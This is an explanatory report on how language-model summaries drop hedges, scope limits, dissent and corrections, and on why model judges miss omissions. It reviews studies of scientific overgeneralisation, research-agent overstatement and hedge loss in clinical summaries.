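# What language-model summaries do to nuance, corrections and disagreement

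## What a summary can lose, and how the loss is measured

Automatic summarisation means using a computer program to shorten a text while keeping what matters. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do this without special training. People now use them to condense research papers, notes of medical consultations, replies to public consultations, essays, and the models' own long conversations. The summaries usually read well, but it is harder to see whether they keep the original's doubts, limits, disagreements and corrections, because a sentence can still read smoothly after a word like "possibly" has been removed.

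In this report, a *summary* is a shorter text meant to stand in for one source. A *synthesis* is one text made from several sources or speakers, who may disagree. *Compaction* replaces a long conversation with a model-written summary so that the model can go on working. Compaction is needed because the context window, the amount of text a model can refer to while it writes, is limited. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, compares this window to working memory. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, so there is reason to shorten the conversation before the space runs out.

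A prompt is the text, including any instructions, that a person or program gives the model. Temperature is a setting that controls randomness. At a low temperature the model keeps to the most probable wording, and at a high one the same prompt can produce quite different summaries. A model judge is a language model that scores another model's output. Vasava and Jiang (2026) point out in *Beyond Scores* that developers also use these scores as training signals. An error that judges overlook may therefore go uncorrected in the models they help to train.

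### An invented discussion

Suppose a librarian pastes these notes into a chat and asks for a summary for the library's board:

> Amir thinks late opening may have brought in more students. The figures cover only the central branch in the exam weeks. Amir, Beth and Carl want to keep late opening. Dana opposes it because she was twice alone in the building at closing time. The board will decide whether to make it permanent.

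She then spots a mistake in her last sentence and adds: "Correction: the board is to decide whether to extend the trial to December, not whether to make late opening permanent."

The model writes: "Late opening has brought in more students. The staff want to keep it, and the board is to decide whether to make late opening permanent."

That is clear and short, and it has lost all four of the things a careful reader would want to keep.

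| Item | In the notes | In the summary | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "may have brought in" | "has brought in" | Alteration: the claim is stronger |
| Scope | Central branch, exam weeks | No place, no dates | Alteration: the claim is broader |
| Dissent | Dana is against it, with a reason | "The staff want to keep it" | Omission |
| Correction | Extend the trial to December | "Make late opening permanent" | Alteration: the first reading stands |

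Omission removes an item from the summary, while alteration keeps it but makes it stronger, broader or differently framed. The border between the two is a little fuzzy because leaving out words can alter a claim, as when the summary drops "central branch". It therefore helps to ask what happened to the claim rather than to the words.

The remaining kind of loss is misweighting, which means giving a position more or less room than its support warrants. "Staff are divided over late opening" mentions the objection but makes a three-to-one split sound nearly even. "One colleague raised a minor concern" gives the objection too little weight. What counts as support depends on the material. For example, it could be the number of people in a public consultation or the strength of the evidence in a set of studies.

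A summary has to leave things out, and many omissions are harmless. The board doesn't need to know, for example, that Amir was the one who mentioned the students. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) grant in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that a concise medical note can legitimately leave out facts from the consultation. An omission is misleading if someone who has only the summary would believe or do something that the source would have prevented. Omitting Dana's objection is clearly misleading by this test, since a board that knew of it might pay for a second person on the evening shift.

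How much a detail matters is a judgement, and graders can disagree about it. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same medical details, the models agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models, given a written grading guide, reached 0.66.

### Why simple checks pass it

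The simplest measure of word overlap is the share of a summary's words that also occur in the source. If the correction counts as part of the source, the librarian's summary scores 23 out of 25, or 92%, since only "has" and "staff" are new. A careful version would read, "Late opening may have brought in more students at the central branch in the exam weeks. Three of the four staff want to keep it; Dana is against it. The board is to decide whether to extend the trial to December." This version keeps all four items in 41 words but scores slightly lower than the worse summary, at 37 out of 41, or 90%.

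ROUGE, a standard overlap score, compares a summary with one that a person wrote rather than with the source. The bad summary would lose some points, but as much for being short as for being wrong, because ROUGE gives "may" no more weight than "in". Scores that compare meaning rather than words can also miss errors. On clinical text, a standard similarity score missed changes in certainty.

A check for invented facts splits the summary into single claims and looks for support for each one. The bad summary makes three claims, and each matches a sentence in the notes almost word for word. A checker looking for made-up names, numbers and events would find nothing. A stricter one could flag "has" in place of "may have", and it would catch the last claim if it took the correction into account. No version of this check would detect that Dana is missing, because it starts from the claims in the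 summary and none of them mentions her.

### Ways to measure the loss

The most direct way to measure loss is to mark items in the source beforehand, then check whether each one appears in the summary. Retention is the share of items still present. For the librarian's summary, it is zero out of four if an altered item counts as lost. The result depends on who chose the items and how loose a paraphrase the checker accepts, and the count doesn't reflect how important each item is.

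It can be hard to establish that a fact is completely missing from a text. In the medical notes that Fox and colleagues worked with, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of their 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact from a note passed verification. Human-written summaries are also unreliable as answer keys. Their audit of 98 reference notes by clinicians found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note.

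Another method has a language model judge summaries against a checklist. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a language model write thirty questions about summaries, including six about certainty. Three of the six are whether the summary presents a tentative or conditional claim from the source as definite, whether it overstates a conclusion by omitting hedging words such as "may" or "suggests", and whether it presents a preliminary finding as an established fact. The judge answers each question with a score from 1 to 10, and a small neural network, trained on English examples that people had labelled, uses the scores to classify the summary as faithful or unfaithful.

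With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the verdicts on news summaries in eight other languages reached a balanced accuracy of 74.9%, compared with 70.1% when the same model was simply asked for a verdict and 50% for a coin flip. This gain is modest, and it applies to the verdict on the whole summary, so it doesn't show how well the certainty questions work by themselves. Two of the thirty questions are also identical word for word. One question covers omitted qualifications that change the interpretation, and another covers claims that the summary generalises into a broader consensus, which would apply to "the staff want to keep it", but none covers whether a speaker's view is missing altogether.

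Researchers can also ask the people summarised to rate the summary. Dana would see at once what is wrong with the librarian's summary, since no outside rater knows better what she meant. But people are good judges mainly of how a text treats their own view. Amir, Beth and Carl might well rate the summary highly, and the average of the four ratings would then look acceptable. The method also requires people who are available and willing to read closely, so it can't be used for most published sources.

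Finally, one can test what a model does with the summary, for example by giving it only the summary, asking it to draft the motion for the board, and checking whether the motion says "permanent" or "December". This matters most for compaction, where the summary exists so that a model can act on it. But a test of compliance (whether the model acts on an instruction) cannot replace a count of retention, because a model can break an instruction that the summary contains in full, or do the right thing by habit when the summary has dropped the instruction. If the output varies randomly, the test must also be repeated to distinguish a loss from chance.

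### How reliable model judges are

Language models do much of the scoring in this field because human judges are slow and expensive. Model judges are much better at detecting errors in a summary than at detecting omissions, which is their best-documented weakness and the one that matters most for measuring what a summary loses.

Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works at a company that evaluates AI systems, built 495 pairs of medical notes for their main test. Each pair had a clean note and a copy with one error: a fact removed in 293 cases, and a fact added or altered in 202. They then measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the clean note, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. In practice, a judge has no clean note for comparison, and results under that condition were worse.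 The two designs that flagged the most omissions caught 40 to 42% of the flawed notes but also flagged 32% of the clean ones.

Their explanation is that "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check. Their remedy is to have the judge list the facts in the transcript first, then look for each one in the note. The better of two versions caught 36.9% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean notes, with a threshold chosen afterward. The eight designs ran on one family of models, without extended reasoning. A judge from a second family showed the same gap between detecting added and missing content but did somewhat better on single notes, so the exact rates may not apply to all judges.

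The same asymmetry appears outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original text and a copy with lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The best model scored about 71% on F1, which counts both misses and false alarms. Three models asked to find inserted lines instead scored at least 86%, and about 99.5% on poems. Those models are old now, but the suggested cause is less likely to be out of date. The attention mechanism works by matching against text that is present, and a deletion leaves nothing to match. Marking the gaps with placeholders improved the scores considerably, but a judge of real summaries does not know where the gaps are.

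Model judges often miss omissions, and making them quicker to report omissions does not solve the problem. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed answer keys with planted errors. Two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A larger model recovered 37.5% of the missing entries, but it also made more than five unsupported additions to each key that had been correct.

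Judges also disagree with each other. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same 1,000 summaries. GPT-5.2 reported invented content in none of them, while Claude reported it in 25.5%. Human raters agreed with Claude in 84% of a sample of the disputed cases. *Rating Roulette* (2025) shows that the same judge is inconsistent across repeated runs, and that agreement with human labels varies greatly between datasets. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), when judging single sentences, the best judge disagreed with a human annotator 10 to 14% of the time and the worst up to 28.6%. There was only one annotator, so some of the disagreement may be human error.

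Some evidence favours model judges. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a model judge with ordinary human annotators on 522 support cases, using an expert's labels as the standard, and the judge did better on almost every metric. But it answered only three narrow yes/no questions: whether the summary covered the customer's issue, whether it captured what the agent had promised, and whether it was true to the conversation. The first two specify what to look for, which fits the medical result fairly well. A judge can probably be trusted to check whether a summary includes Dana's objection, but much less to notice unprompted that someone's objection is missing.

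Research on the internal workings of judge models has a similar gap. Vasava and Jiang planted eight types of error in summaries, including swapped names, changed numbers and negations, but none was an omission or a dropped hedge. Their method needs an altered word at a known position, and an omission leaves no such word.

### Whether summarisation is already solved

Several researchers have argued that language models have more or less solved summarisation. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) identifies three grounds for this view: people prefer model summaries to human ones, model judges do too, and model summaries contain fewer invented facts. The paper repeats all three comparisons with five models from spring 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on Chinese novels, science papers, news, conference talks and EU law.

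The result reversed when people judged the summaries. Crowd workers blindly ranked one human and five model summaries for each of 1,820 samples, and they preferred the human summary to a given model's 66 to 90% of the time. On separate five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 higher on coherence. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies asked for a single overall verdict, which let raters judge by fluency instead of content. This is plausible but can't fully explain the difference, because their own 66 to 90% figure also comes from overall rankings.

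Model judges preferred the human summaries more strongly than the crowd did, choosing them in 70 to 95% of comparisons when no model could judge its own work. The judges matched the human majority on 71.5 to 84.2% of pairs, depending on the judge and the quality being rated, so their preferences are supporting but fallible evidence.

The paper argues that earlier studies of invented facts checked claims only against the source, and so counted correct background knowledge as invention. When claims could also be checked against web evidence, human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 better than model summaries on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the source alone, human summaries scored worse than the models' on the science papers, where human writers often explain things to lay readers. On the other four collections, human summaries scored better with or without web evidence, so adding it explains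 less of the result than one might expect.

These findings make it hard to maintain that summarisation in general is solved, but they are weaker evidence about nuance. The prompt for science papers included an instruction to preserve hedged statements, and the prompt for news included one to report conflicting versions, but none of the ratings or scores separately measures whether the models followed these instructions. The collections contain no clinical notes or conversations. VeriScore, one of the four factuality scores, discards opinions and hypothetical statements before scoring.

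## Scientific findings stated more broadly than in the papers

The findings in a research paper apply to particular patients, doses and periods, and a summary can drop these limits, as the librarian's summary dropped the central branch and the exam weeks. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often language models broaden claims in this way. They had ten models summarise scientific texts and compared 4,900 summaries with the originals. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts, the short overviews at the start of research papers, and 600 were of full articles. People did the scoring, so the weaknesses of model judges don't affect the results.

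Peters and Chin-Yee took 200 abstracts from eight leading journals, half from general medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature*. They also used 100 full articles, all reporting clinical studies. They first tested four models in early 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, and added six newer ones in March 2025, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

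### Three ways to broaden a claim

The coders looked for three changes. One replaces a quantified claim with a *generic*, a present-tense statement about a whole category that gives no quantity. "Children like sweets", for example, leaves open whether some, most or all children do. In one trial, two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by LLaMA 3.3, a model from Meta, described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This description omits the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks. It also calls the drug safe, although the conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote from the abstract doesn't mention safety.

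Summaries can also broaden a finding by changing the past tense to the present. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats of a certain kind than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The present tense makes a result about the people in the study read like a general rule.

The remaining change turns a description into a recommendation. One abstract stated that its findings had "immediate implications for government communicators", but Claude 2 wrote that these communicators "should consider" more formal designs.

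A text counted as *generalised* if it had at least one conclusion with any of these features, and as *restricted* otherwise. Two coders classified the texts. As a check, a third person classified 100 of them without knowing which came from models. Agreement was high (kappa 0.79 to 0.95).

The three features overlap, since a generic is in the present tense by definition. In Peters and Chin-Yee's detailed breakdown for the four older models, the number of summaries that became generalised exactly equals the number that moved from past to present tense in every condition. A text therefore seems to have counted as generalised whenever it stated a result in the present tense. That makes the coding reliable, but very mild changes also count. DeepSeek changed "bariatric surgery was associated with" fewer cancers to "is associated with", and this has the same weight in the totals as the dulaglutide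 summary.

### Results for the medical abstracts

The clearest figures come from the 100 medical abstracts, only 20 of which had a generalised conclusion. The models summarised them under up to three prompts. The simple prompt asked only for a summary. The step-by-step prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work through the problem in steps, a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research. The accuracy prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries out of 100 had a generalised conclusion.

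| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
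| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | not tested |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to do worse and suggest preference training as one cause. The table only partly supports the trend. ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 did much worse than their predecessors, but under the simple prompt DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 did better than the older GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2.

The older and newer models were also accessed differently, which complicates the comparison. The figures for the older models come from a programming interface with the temperature set at 0.7, whereas five of the six newer models ran in chat interfaces, which hide their settings. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because results from chat interfaces did not differ significantly overall from those at a temperature of 0.7, and LLaMA 3.3, the worst performer, ran through a programming interface.

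Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close. It generalised 40 abstracts (p = 0.064), while ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among six models that overgeneralised, generalised 41 (p = 0.047). In their methods section, they set a stricter threshold of 0.025 for this analysis because they were running several analyses. By that threshold, the ChatGPT-4.5 result is not significant either, and the count falls to five models out of ten. Both models still generalised about twice as many texts as the abstracts' own authors did.

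Claude 2's figure of 19 looks almost perfect because it is a net figure, in which narrowed findings offset broadened ones. Across all 200 abstracts, Claude 2 broadened the findings of 10 and narrowed those of 13. Most of the other models rarely narrowed findings. ChatGPT-4o, for example, broadened the findings of 48 medical abstracts under the simple prompt and narrowed those of 3.

By contrast, 88 of the 100 multidisciplinary abstracts already had a generalised conclusion, so there was little left to broaden. Only the four older models summarised both sets. Subtracting their medical results from their totals leaves between 83 and 91 generalised summaries under the simple prompt, about the same as the originals. The effect therefore comes almost entirely from medicine, where leading journals favour the past tense and cautious conclusions. It may well appear in other fields with similar habits,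 but the study can't show that.

### Reading the odds ratios

Most of the published comparisons are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Among the medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion and 80 did not, so the odds were 20/80, or 0.25. For ChatGPT-4o under the simple prompt, the odds were 65/35, or about 1.86. Dividing 1.86 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of about 7.4.

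The published odds ratio for ChatGPT-4o is about 9. It comes from a statistical model that covers all the prompts and adjusts for temperature, repeated tests and differences between abstracts. But the share of generalised texts rose from 20% to 65%, which is 3.25 times the original share. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of shares widens as the shares get larger. LLaMA 3.3 has an odds ratio of about 39, although its share under the simple prompt was about four and a half times that of the abstracts.

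The same caution applies to the paper's best-known number, an odds ratio of 4.85 between models and human experts. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported it as chatbots being "five times more likely" to oversimplify. If the experts had generalised in 30% of their summaries, that odds ratio would put the models at about 68%, which is a little over twice as often and still a large difference.

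### The comparison with experts

Peters and Chin-Yee used the 100 full medical articles for this comparison. Each had a matching summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest in which medical experts summarise new research for other clinicians. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The models' summaries generalised significantly more often, with odds 6.72 times those of the articles and 4.85 times those of the experts' summaries.

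These ratios pool 600 summaries, 400 of them from some form of GPT-4 Turbo. Converting the published coefficients gives separate odds ratios, relative to the experts, of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through the API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison with human writers did not include any Claude models, which did best on abstracts.

The experts and the models also had different tasks. The experts knew they were writing for clinicians. The models received a version of the simple prompt that also produced a title, and, as Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings* points out, nobody told them to write for experts. That instruction might have made them more careful. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge this and add that other writers, such as university press officers, may exaggerate more than medical experts. Their result shows that these models generalised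 more than specialists writing for specialists. How the models compare with journalists or students is an open question.

### An accuracy prompt that backfired

Across the models that received it, the prompt asking for accuracy raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.90 compared with the simple prompt, the opposite of what one would expect. The increase was largest for DeepSeek, from 46 generalised summaries to 87. ChatGPT-4o went from 65 to 80.

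Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with "ironic rebound" in people, where trying not to think of something brings it to mind. They present this as untested, and more ordinary explanations are possible. A single generalised conclusion makes a whole summary count as generalised, and the analysis does not control for length. If the prompt led the models to write longer summaries, they had more chances to generalise. The instruction was also vague about what counts as inaccurate, and a model can avoid wrong numbers and names while still putting everything in the present tense.

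Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count instead fell from 31 under the simple prompt to 24 under the accuracy prompt. The difference is only seven summaries, and no other Claude model received the accuracy prompt, so this is weak evidence that the Claude family responds differently. It does show that the prompt doesn't backfire with every model. The step-by-step prompt had no significant effect overall, though it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count to 39 and lowered LLaMA 3.3's to 76.

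Temperature made a clearer difference. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a setting of 0 than at 0.7. If half of a model's summaries were generalised at 0.7, about one in five would be at 0. The result is based on 400 summaries at temperature 0. Many chat interfaces don't let people change the setting, so it is mainly developers who can use this remedy.

### Whether broader means wrong

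The coders marked a claim as broader whether or not the evidence justified it. This is the main point of Matt Grawitch's critique, *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, which argues that the study measures fidelity to wording and cannot separate exaggeration from reasonable inference. Grawitch writes that abstracts are among the most compressed and cautious parts of a paper, while scientists are expected to use the discussion section to explain what their results might mean beyond the sample. Readers want some of that interpretation from a summary too, but any of it looks like an error when the summary is judged against an abstract. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) similarly cautions that confident language does not establish that a claim is overstated.

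Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated part of this. They accept that many generalisations are warranted and that science could not do without them, and they say they did not check which ones were. They compare summaries with the source text because they think someone who asks only for a summary should get the claims that the text makes. If a study's researchers chose not to recommend a treatment, a summary that recommends it misreports them, even if the treatment turns out to work.

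The comparison with full articles also answers one of Grawitch's objections. He expects the generalising to happen in the discussion section, but full articles include that section, and the models still generalised more than the articles did. His central objection remains unanswered, because nobody assessed whether the evidence supported the broader claims.

The examples suggest that both sides are partly right. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" for bariatric surgery is unlikely to affect what readers believe or do. A more serious change appears in DeepSeek's summary of a study that tested a procedure for patients at risk of losing a limb. The study found that the procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" when other options had run out, but DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option". Doctors can perform a procedure successfully without it helping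 the patient, and a doctor who read only the summary might refer patients because of the word "effective".

The paper counts both cases equally in its totals and does not sort them by seriousness, so its percentages are not rates of misleading summaries. Utrecht University's news release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, broadened the finding by saying that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure is the difference between LLaMA 3.3's 93 generalised summaries under the accuracy prompt and the 20 generalised abstracts. It measures how broadly findings are stated, not whether they are inaccurate.

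### How people and models interpret generics

Whether broader wording does harm depends partly on how readers interpret it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested this with 192 laypeople, 240 people with postgraduate or professional degrees, and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They took 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine and wrote each as a generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. Each model answered the same questions in 50 separate chats.

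Wording had a modest effect on how widely participants thought a claim applied. Across all groups, they rated the past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than the generics, and the hedged versions 0.30 points lower. They also found the past-tense claims very slightly more credible, which should reassure scientists who worry that a careful statement will seem weak.

The differences between groups were about as large. Biomedical researchers rated the generics 0.48 points narrower than laypeople did, and psychologists 0.32 points narrower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points broader than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points broader. Both models also rated the generics as much more credible, ChatGPT-5 by more than a point. An expert may therefore intend a generic more narrowly than lay readers or these models interpret it.

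Lay readers also interpreted the past-tense claims broadly, though somewhat less so than the generics. This weakens the case for one remedy Peters and Chin-Yee proposed in 2025, that developers add a hidden instruction to report scientific results in the past tense. It also makes their original figures less alarming. If lay readers see little difference between "was effective" and "is effective", many of the tense shifts behind those figures may have little effect on what they believe. The shifts would matter more for experts, who do notice the difference.

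Peters and colleagues also asked people and ChatGPT-5 which wording best reports a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Of the people who chose one, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% preferred the generic claim "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic claim in 26 of 50 chats. In one of those chats, its stated reason was that hedging can "dilute the message" for readers who aren't experts.

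This could help explain why models write so many generics, but the evidence is weak. The experiment didn't involve writing summaries, and fifty chats with one model are more like repeated runs of one system than responses from fifty people. DeepSeek-V3.1 also doesn't fit the explanation well. It rated generics as more widely applicable than any other group did, yet it chose one as the best wording in only 2 of 50 chats. It sometimes justified its high ratings by citing other research on the topic, which could be reasonable for a well-established finding.

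### Evidence from newer models

The 2025 percentages come from models tested up to March of that year, and no known replication covers models from late 2025 or 2026. Grawitch tried the three prompts on the paper itself with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the shifts did not reliably appear. He rightly calls this anecdotal, since he tested only one article.

The nearest substantial evidence comes from a harder task, writing reports from many sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined such reports by seven AI systems. For each main conclusion in a report, one model searched the cited documents for supporting passages and another searched for passages that limited or contradicted it. A model judge then scored the conclusion from 1 to 5, where 1 meant that it fairly matched the evidence. This score measures whether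 the evidence supports the claim, which Grawitch found that the 2025 coding did not do.

Overstatement was common. On one set of research questions, 29% of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Luna scored 3 or more, the level that Singha Roy and colleagues treat as materially misleading. The figure was 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Conclusions repeatedly left out the fact that a result held only in a particular experimental setting, much as in the dulaglutide summary.

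These rates are rough. A person who scored 73 conclusions by the same rubric agreed with only 62% of the judge's ratings of 3 or more. Models in general have trouble judging scope. *Sci2Pol* (2025), which tests how well models turn papers into policy briefs, found that they often label overstated claims as fully supported. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute rates because the same judge scored every condition.

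In one of those comparisons, Singha Roy and colleagues instructed Luna and Sonnet 5 to match the strength of their claims to the evidence, and overstatement fell. With the instructions alone, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 26% for Luna and from 61% to 44% for Sonnet 5. When the models also had the full text of the documents they had cited, the shares fell to 12% and 25%. The full text matters because both models had worked mostly from search results. Luna had opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%, so their input may have lacked many of the qualifications they left out.

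Asking models to be careful can therefore work, at least for these two models when they are given the evidence. The most likely reason for the contrast with 2025 is that the newer instructions addressed the strength of claims, while the old prompt only warned against inaccuracies. But this is a guess, because the models and the task also changed.

The results give less support to another piece of advice from 2025, to use Claude for summarising science. On all four sets of questions, both Claude models overstated their conclusions more often than either GPT model. Sonnet 5's tendency not to open pages does not fully explain this. Given the full documents and no extra instructions, it still overstated 51% of its conclusions, compared with 23% for Luna. Claude may still be better at summarising a single abstract, which is a simpler task than writing a report from many sources, but nobody has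 published a test that settles this for the current models.

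## Possible diagnoses rewritten as definite ones

A doctor who reads "possible pneumonia" in a patient's record may order another scan, but may start treatment if the word "possible" has been dropped. Losing a hedge here can therefore do more harm than changing the tense in a summary of a scientific abstract. *ReEvalMed* (2025) notes that unjustified certainty in radiology reports can mislead treatment. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) measured how often language models lose such hedges when they summarise or rewrite clinical text.

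### How the benchmark works

Du and colleagues took 1,200 documents from two widely used collections of clinical text, 200 each of six types, including discharge diagnoses, radiology findings and pathology reports. A program searched them for cues, which are words that show how certain the writer is, and paired each cue with the diagnosis or finding it applies to. In "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded", for example, the cue "cannot be excluded" is paired with "pulmonary embolism". The search produced 9,184 pairs at five levels of certainty.

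| Level | Example cues | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certain absent | "no evidence of", "negative for" | 3,233 |
| Probable | "likely", "suggestive of" | 2,147 |
| Possible | "may represent", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 |
| Not asserted | "rule out", "workup for" | 706 |

"Not asserted" covers conditions that a note mentions only as things to check or monitor. There is no level for a diagnosis that the note states outright. The program assigned the labels using fixed rules, without a language model.

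Three models then processed the documents at temperature 0: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. One task was to write a brief handoff summary for the next clinician, and the other was to rewrite the document in plain language for the patient "without changing its meaning". Each model did both tasks with a basic prompt and with a longer one that added several rules, including "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements."

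To score an output, Du and colleagues first looked for each diagnosis in it. They accepted the same words, a standardised form of them, or a phrase that a medical vocabulary links to the same concept. If the diagnosis was there, they checked whether it had kept its level of certainty, become definite, become more certain but not definite, or become more hedged.

### What survived

The table gives percentages with the basic prompt, then with the longer one. The middle two columns cover only the diagnoses that remained in the output. The last column is the product of the first two rates, which is the share of all source pairs kept intact.

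| Model and task | Diagnosis present | Same level | Definite | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, summary | 55 → 68 | 43 → 63 | 42 → 25 | 24 → 42 |
| Gemini, summary | 50 → 62 | 46 → 63 | 38 → 24 | 23 → 39 |
| gpt-oss, summary | 53 → 59 | 44 → 56 | 38 → 29 | 24 → 33 |
| Claude, patient rewrite | 33 → 37 | 34 → 43 | 45 → 40 | 11 → 16 |
| Gemini, patient rewrite | 47 → 48 | 39 → 46 | 43 → 37 | 18 → 22 |
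| gpt-oss, patient rewrite | 48 → 51 | 38 → 48 | 43 → 34 | 18 → 24 |

With the basic prompt, 34 to 46% of the diagnoses that remained in the summaries kept their original level of certainty, and 38 to 45% became definite. About 4 to 6% moved part of the way towards certainty, and 1 to 2% became more hedged. The longer prompt improved every model's results on both tasks, but the best result was still only 62.5% at the right level.

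These rates leave out the diagnoses missing from the summaries, which is why the last column is so much lower. Gemini's basic summaries kept 50% of the diagnoses, 45.6% of those at the right level, so they preserved about 23% of the source pairs. With the longer prompt, they preserved about 39%. Not all the missing pairs are errors, because more than a third of the pairs record that a condition is absent, and a short handoff summary doesn't need to list every condition the patient doesn't have.

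### Clinicians' summaries and patients' rewrites

Du and colleagues conclude that overstated certainty is a greater risk in text for patients than in text for clinicians. They find this worrying because patients usually can't check the evidence themselves and may take a definite statement at face value. All three models kept the right level of certainty less often in the rewrites for patients.

The results differ when counted as a share of all source pairs. Out of every 100 source pairs, Gemini made 19 definite in its summaries and 20 in its patient rewrites, while gpt-oss made 20 and 21 definite. Claude made 23 definite in its summaries but only 15 in its rewrites, because the rewrites dropped two thirds of the diagnoses. Patients would therefore see about as many falsely definite diagnoses as clinicians, or fewer, but also fewer correctly hedged ones.

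The longer prompt helped mainly by getting more hedged diagnoses into the text at all. By the same count, the number of intact pairs per 100 in Gemini's summaries rose by 16, while the number that became definite fell by only 4. In Claude's patient rewrites, the number that became definite stayed at 15.

That makes sense, because the longer prompt also told the models to preserve the original "level of detail as closely as possible". Du and colleagues did not test the rule about hedges separately or report how long the outputs were, so some of the gain may come from longer summaries. Still, the result is closer to the finding for research reports, where instructions about the strength of claims helped, than to the finding for scientific abstracts, where a vague request for accuracy backfired.

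BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity of meaning, would have revealed little of this. Du and colleagues describe it as around 82% in all conditions, though their detailed figures run from 82.0 to 86.5%. The score ranks the twelve conditions in almost the same order as the share of diagnoses that kept their level, but that share ranges from 34 to 63%, while the score varies by less than five points. A hospital that saw only the 84.7% for Gemini's basic summaries would have no reason to suspect that more than half of the surviving diagnoses had lost their level.

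### Recognising a hedge and keeping it

Du and colleagues tested whether Gemini understands the cues, since misunderstanding them could explain the losses. They used 500 pairs, 100 from each of the five levels. For each pair, they gave the model a short snippet, the name of one diagnosis in it, and definitions of the levels, then asked it to quote the cue and choose the level. It chose the correct level 78.4% of the time. It did best on absent conditions (an F1 of 94.6) and worst on "possible" (67.0), which is easy to confuse with the neighbouring levels.

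With five snippets at once, Gemini still labelled 81.6% correctly. But it put all five in the right order, from most to least certain, in only 48% of cases, compared with 86% when ranking two snippets.

Du and colleagues infer that the models can recognise uncertainty but don't prioritise keeping it when summaries must also be brief and fluent. Their other results offer some support. Most of the recorded changes in Gemini's summaries removed the cue altogether, whereas if the model had mainly confused neighbouring levels, there should have been many small shifts, some towards certainty and some away from it. The longer prompt also raised the share at the right level from 46 to 63%, so the model could keep more hedges than it did by default.

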